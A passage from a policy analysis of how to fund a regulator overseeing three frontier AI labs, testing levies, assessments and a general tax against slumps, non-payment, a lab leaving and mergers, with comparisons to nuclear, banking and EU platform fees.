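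The levy's shortfall in a slump is smaller if a boom comes first. If revenue doubles and then falls by 40%, it ends up at $126 billion, above where it started. The levy then raises $126 million against a need of $149 million, leaving a gap of $23 million, compared with $42 million without the boom.

The assessment has no gap because its rate rises from 0.1% to 0.167% as the labs' revenue falls. That is still very little, but the split can produce odd results if the labs don't all shrink together. If the whole fall happened at the largest lab, taking its revenue from $60 billion to $18 billion, the $40 billion lab's bill would rise from $40 million to about $67 million, although nothing about that lab had changed. Averaging each lab's revenue over three years would soften the jump.

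The general tax passes this test only because the treasury covers the loss. In a real slump the treasury would lose other revenue too, and legislators looking for savings might not repeat last year's vote.

A slump became easier to imagine in autumn 2026. On 25 November the Nasdaq-100, an index dominated by technology companies, briefly traded 20% below its October record, and Anthropic's shares fell to 11% below their offer price (CNA, *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74*, 2026). Investors doubted that AI spending would pay off and worried about how companies would finance it as interest rates rose (The Irish Times, *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks*, 2026). By 3 December Anthropic's shares had rebounded to 45% above the offer price.

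A revenue levy raises less when sales are weak, but not when share prices fall. OpenAI ended November with annualised revenue of $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal forecast, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). A levy on that revenue would have stopped growing but not fallen. A levy on computing might raise less than expected if data-center construction slows. UBS analysts estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk about 30% of the US data-center capacity due to be added in 2028, according to The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026).

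### When a lab stops paying

A lab might stop paying because it disputes its bill or has run out of cash. Under a general tax, the treasury loses $40 million and the tax office pursues the debt, while the overseers carry on as before. Under each of the other designs, the oversight body loses about 38% of its budget.

Nobody makes up a missing levy payment unless the law requires it. If the oversight body cuts everything by the same proportion, its teams at the three labs shrink from 29, 23 and 8 people to 18, 14 and 5, so the two labs that paid lose 14 overseers between them because the third didn't. Withdrawing all 23 officials from the lab in dispute would save only $23 million, and might be what that lab wanted.

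Under an assessment, the body can add the missing $40 million to the other labs' next bills. The largest lab would then owe $97 million instead of $60 million, and the smallest $8 million instead of $5 million. Both would want the dispute settled quickly, but they might also go to court themselves.

A lab's refusal to pay causes the worst problem when the money funds embedded staff, even though the sum is the same. If the law ties each team's pay to its own lab's bill, a lab can remove its overseers by refusing to pay, perhaps just after they have found something serious. The regulator should therefore pay every official from one common account and keep the team in place while it collects the debt. Making payment a condition of operating, as New York's RAISE Act does, would also discourage refusals.

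A dispute among legislators, by contrast, hurts the designs that need a yearly vote. The fees that reactor owners pay the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) go to the Treasury's general fund (NRC, 2014). When Congress failed to pass a budget, the commission shut down except for critical work, according to a notice on its web page *Annual fees*. The shutdown also reduced the hours it could bill to individual plants, which helped push up the flat fee they all pay.

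### When a payer leaves for good

A regulator can quickly lose income when large firms leave its supervision. In 2004 the two largest banks that New York State supervised, HSBC and JPMorgan Chase, switched to federal supervision. They had provided 30% of the state banking department's operating budget, according to its *2004 Annual Report*. The state's superintendent of banks wrote that a federal decision that year to exempt national banks from state consumer laws had made the switch easier, though it wasn't the only reason.

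The department survived because it had other companies to charge. It regulated more than 3,400 firms but had been getting its funding from about a tenth of them, mainly banks. State legislators quickly let it bill the rest, including mortgage brokers and check cashers, in time for the 2005 billing cycle. A regulator of three labs would have no other companies to charge unless the law named some in advance, such as cloud companies or large businesses that build products on frontier models. Those companies would object to paying for the oversight of other companies' models.

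Nuclear power has lost payers more slowly. The commission divides most of its reactor costs equally among the plants' reactors, so each closure raises the fee for the rest. When two reactors at San Onofre in California closed, NRC's *Revision of Fee Schedules Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2014* (2014) listed the loss as one of three reasons for higher fees, along with the end of automatic budget cuts and of a one-time credit of about $20 million. A year later there was one reactor fewer, but the fee fell by 3.8% (NRC) because a drop in the commission's budget from $1,055.9 million to $1,015.3 million (Federal Register, *Revision of Fee Schedules Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2015*, 2015) outweighed the closure.

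In 2018, with more plants due to close, owners still worried that the last ones running would have to pay for everything. *NRC Open to Dialogue on Fee Collection*, a blog post by the industry's trade association, NEI, described that concern. The fee cap that Congress passed the next year was partly a response. Its stated purpose, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *General Authority of Commission*, includes not burdening the remaining owners unfairly when reactors close early.

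Reactor fees have stayed below the cap. In fiscal 2026, each of 95 reactors owed $5.554 million, against a limit of $6.537 million, according to NRC's *Fee Schedules Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). The commission had cut its staff from about 3,800 to about 3,250 in the years before the cap. An AI regulator that lost a payer might not be able to shrink in the same way.

The number of payers makes the biggest difference. At the 2026 fee, one more reactor closure would add about $59,000, or 1%, to every other reactor's bill. If the $40 billion lab left the country's market for good, the overseers would no longer need its team of 23, but they would still have to build tests and buy computing, so their costs might fall only to $82 million. Under an assessment, the two remaining labs would have to pay 26% more than before. A levy would raise $65 million, leaving a $17 million gap.

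A merger would cause a less obvious problem. If the largest lab bought the middle one, the levy would still raise $105 million because total revenue wouldn't change, but one company would supply 95% of the money.

### Protections and their costs

A levy needs a floor and a ceiling on what it raises. The floor could be $105 million, adjusted each year for pay. If a 0.1% rate raised less than that, the law would automatically increase the rate, to 0.167% in the slump test. The labs would pay $42 million more in a bad year, so they will probably ask the treasury to cover the difference. The ceiling would follow the square-root rule, as in the capped levy described earlier, and anything above it would go to the treasury or a reserve. If the ceiling were not also adjusted for pay, the oversight body would be $42 million short whenever revenue doubled and pay rose by half.

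A reserve helps when revenue falls faster than officials can react. The $61 million surplus from one year of the growth test would cover the slump test's $42 million annual shortfall for about 17 months. An assessment isn't designed to produce a surplus, so the labs would have to pay extra to create a reserve. Adding 10% to every bill would take four years to raise $42 million. The money would go unused in the meantime, and legislators might be tempted to take it, or to leave it unspent as Congress did with the harbor tax.

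The European Commission has chosen not to keep a reserve of this kind. It spent €15.65 million less than planned on supervising online platforms in 2025 and will count the surplus towards its 2027 costs (European Commission, *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council*, 2026). Platforms benefit from the underspending, but the Commission has nothing extra to draw on if one of them stops paying.

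Every platform paid its 2025 bill by the 31 December deadline, although the same report lists eleven court cases over the fees. Meta, Google, Amazon and TikTok are among the companies suing. They object to how the Commission counts users and calculates profits across a whole corporate group (MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026)). The Commission also collects each year's money before the year begins, so it would know if a platform refused to pay before spending anything for that year.

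An AI law should likewise make labs pay while they appeal. If a court cut the $40 billion lab's bill by a quarter after two years, the regulator would have to refund $20 million plus about $1.5 million in interest at 5%, which a reserve could cover. Requiring payment during an appeal does little good if the lab can't pay. OpenAI has more than $130 billion on its balance sheet, so that isn't an immediate worry, but it loses money and has committed to around $750 billion of computing by 2030.

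A minimum appropriation protects the body when legislators fail to agree on a new budget. The law could provide last year's budget in that case, adjusted for pay. It could also make the treasury cover shortfalls in a levy or an assessment. Taxpayers would then risk $42 million in the slump test and $40 million in the dispute test, though they might recover the second sum. A less visible risk is that legislators come to treat the minimum as the normal amount. With a general tax, a flat minimum would not reduce the $44 million gap in the growth test.

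The rate also needs a review, perhaps every two years. If revenue doubled in both years, the levy would raise $420 million in the second, twice what the overseers needed, so the ceiling would have to stay in place until the review. Each review gives the labs a chance to lobby, so the old rate should stay in force until legislators agree on a new one.

### Signs that funding is falling behind

A regulator's budget can grow while its staff shrinks. In fiscal 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget grew by $27.4 million, but the number of staff working directly on its programmes fell by 7%, mainly because people took a resignation offer or left on their own. Its hourly rate rose from $318 to $337, largely because it had to spread its overheads over fewer staff hours. An AI oversight body should compare its headcount with the number its staffing formula gives. If revenue doubles and it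 still has 60 staff, it has 71% of the 85 it needs.

Vacancies show why the numbers differ. A body short of money has few posts to fill, while one with money and many empty posts is probably hiring too slowly or paying too little. The European Commission's platform supervisors had the second problem in 2025. They hired 80 people, but later than planned, and spent only 73% of the forecast budget, so more money wouldn't have helped much.

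The pay gap between the regulator and the labs is a useful early warning, because staff usually leave after it widens. The regulator could compare its offers with the labs' offers for similar jobs and record how many candidates turn it down for a lab. Labs don't publish what they pay for each job, so the law may have to require them to report it confidentially.

To see how the shortage affects its work, the body should count the planned examinations that didn't start on time, and separate those the lab delayed from those the body had no staff for. It should also track the hours it spends on supervision. At Silicon Valley Bank, supervisors' hours fell in 2020 while the bank was growing fast.

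The most important number is probably the share of new models and major updates that overseers examine before anyone, including the lab's own staff, uses them. Suppose the three labs put 24 into use this year and the overseers examine 18 first, or 75%. If the labs produce 48 next year and the overseers can still examine only 18, the share falls to 38%. The law has to define a major update, because a lab could otherwise call almost anything minor. It also has to make labs report models they use only internally, because overseers can't otherwise know how many they missed. A short test shouldn't count the same as a thorough one, so the body should also publish the average hours spent per model.

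A regulator that wants a bigger budget has a reason to make these figures look bad, for instance by leaving posts empty or planning more examinations than it can carry out. A government auditor should therefore collect the figures every year. The law could bring the rate review forward if the share of models examined fell below a set level, such as 60%, for two years in a row.
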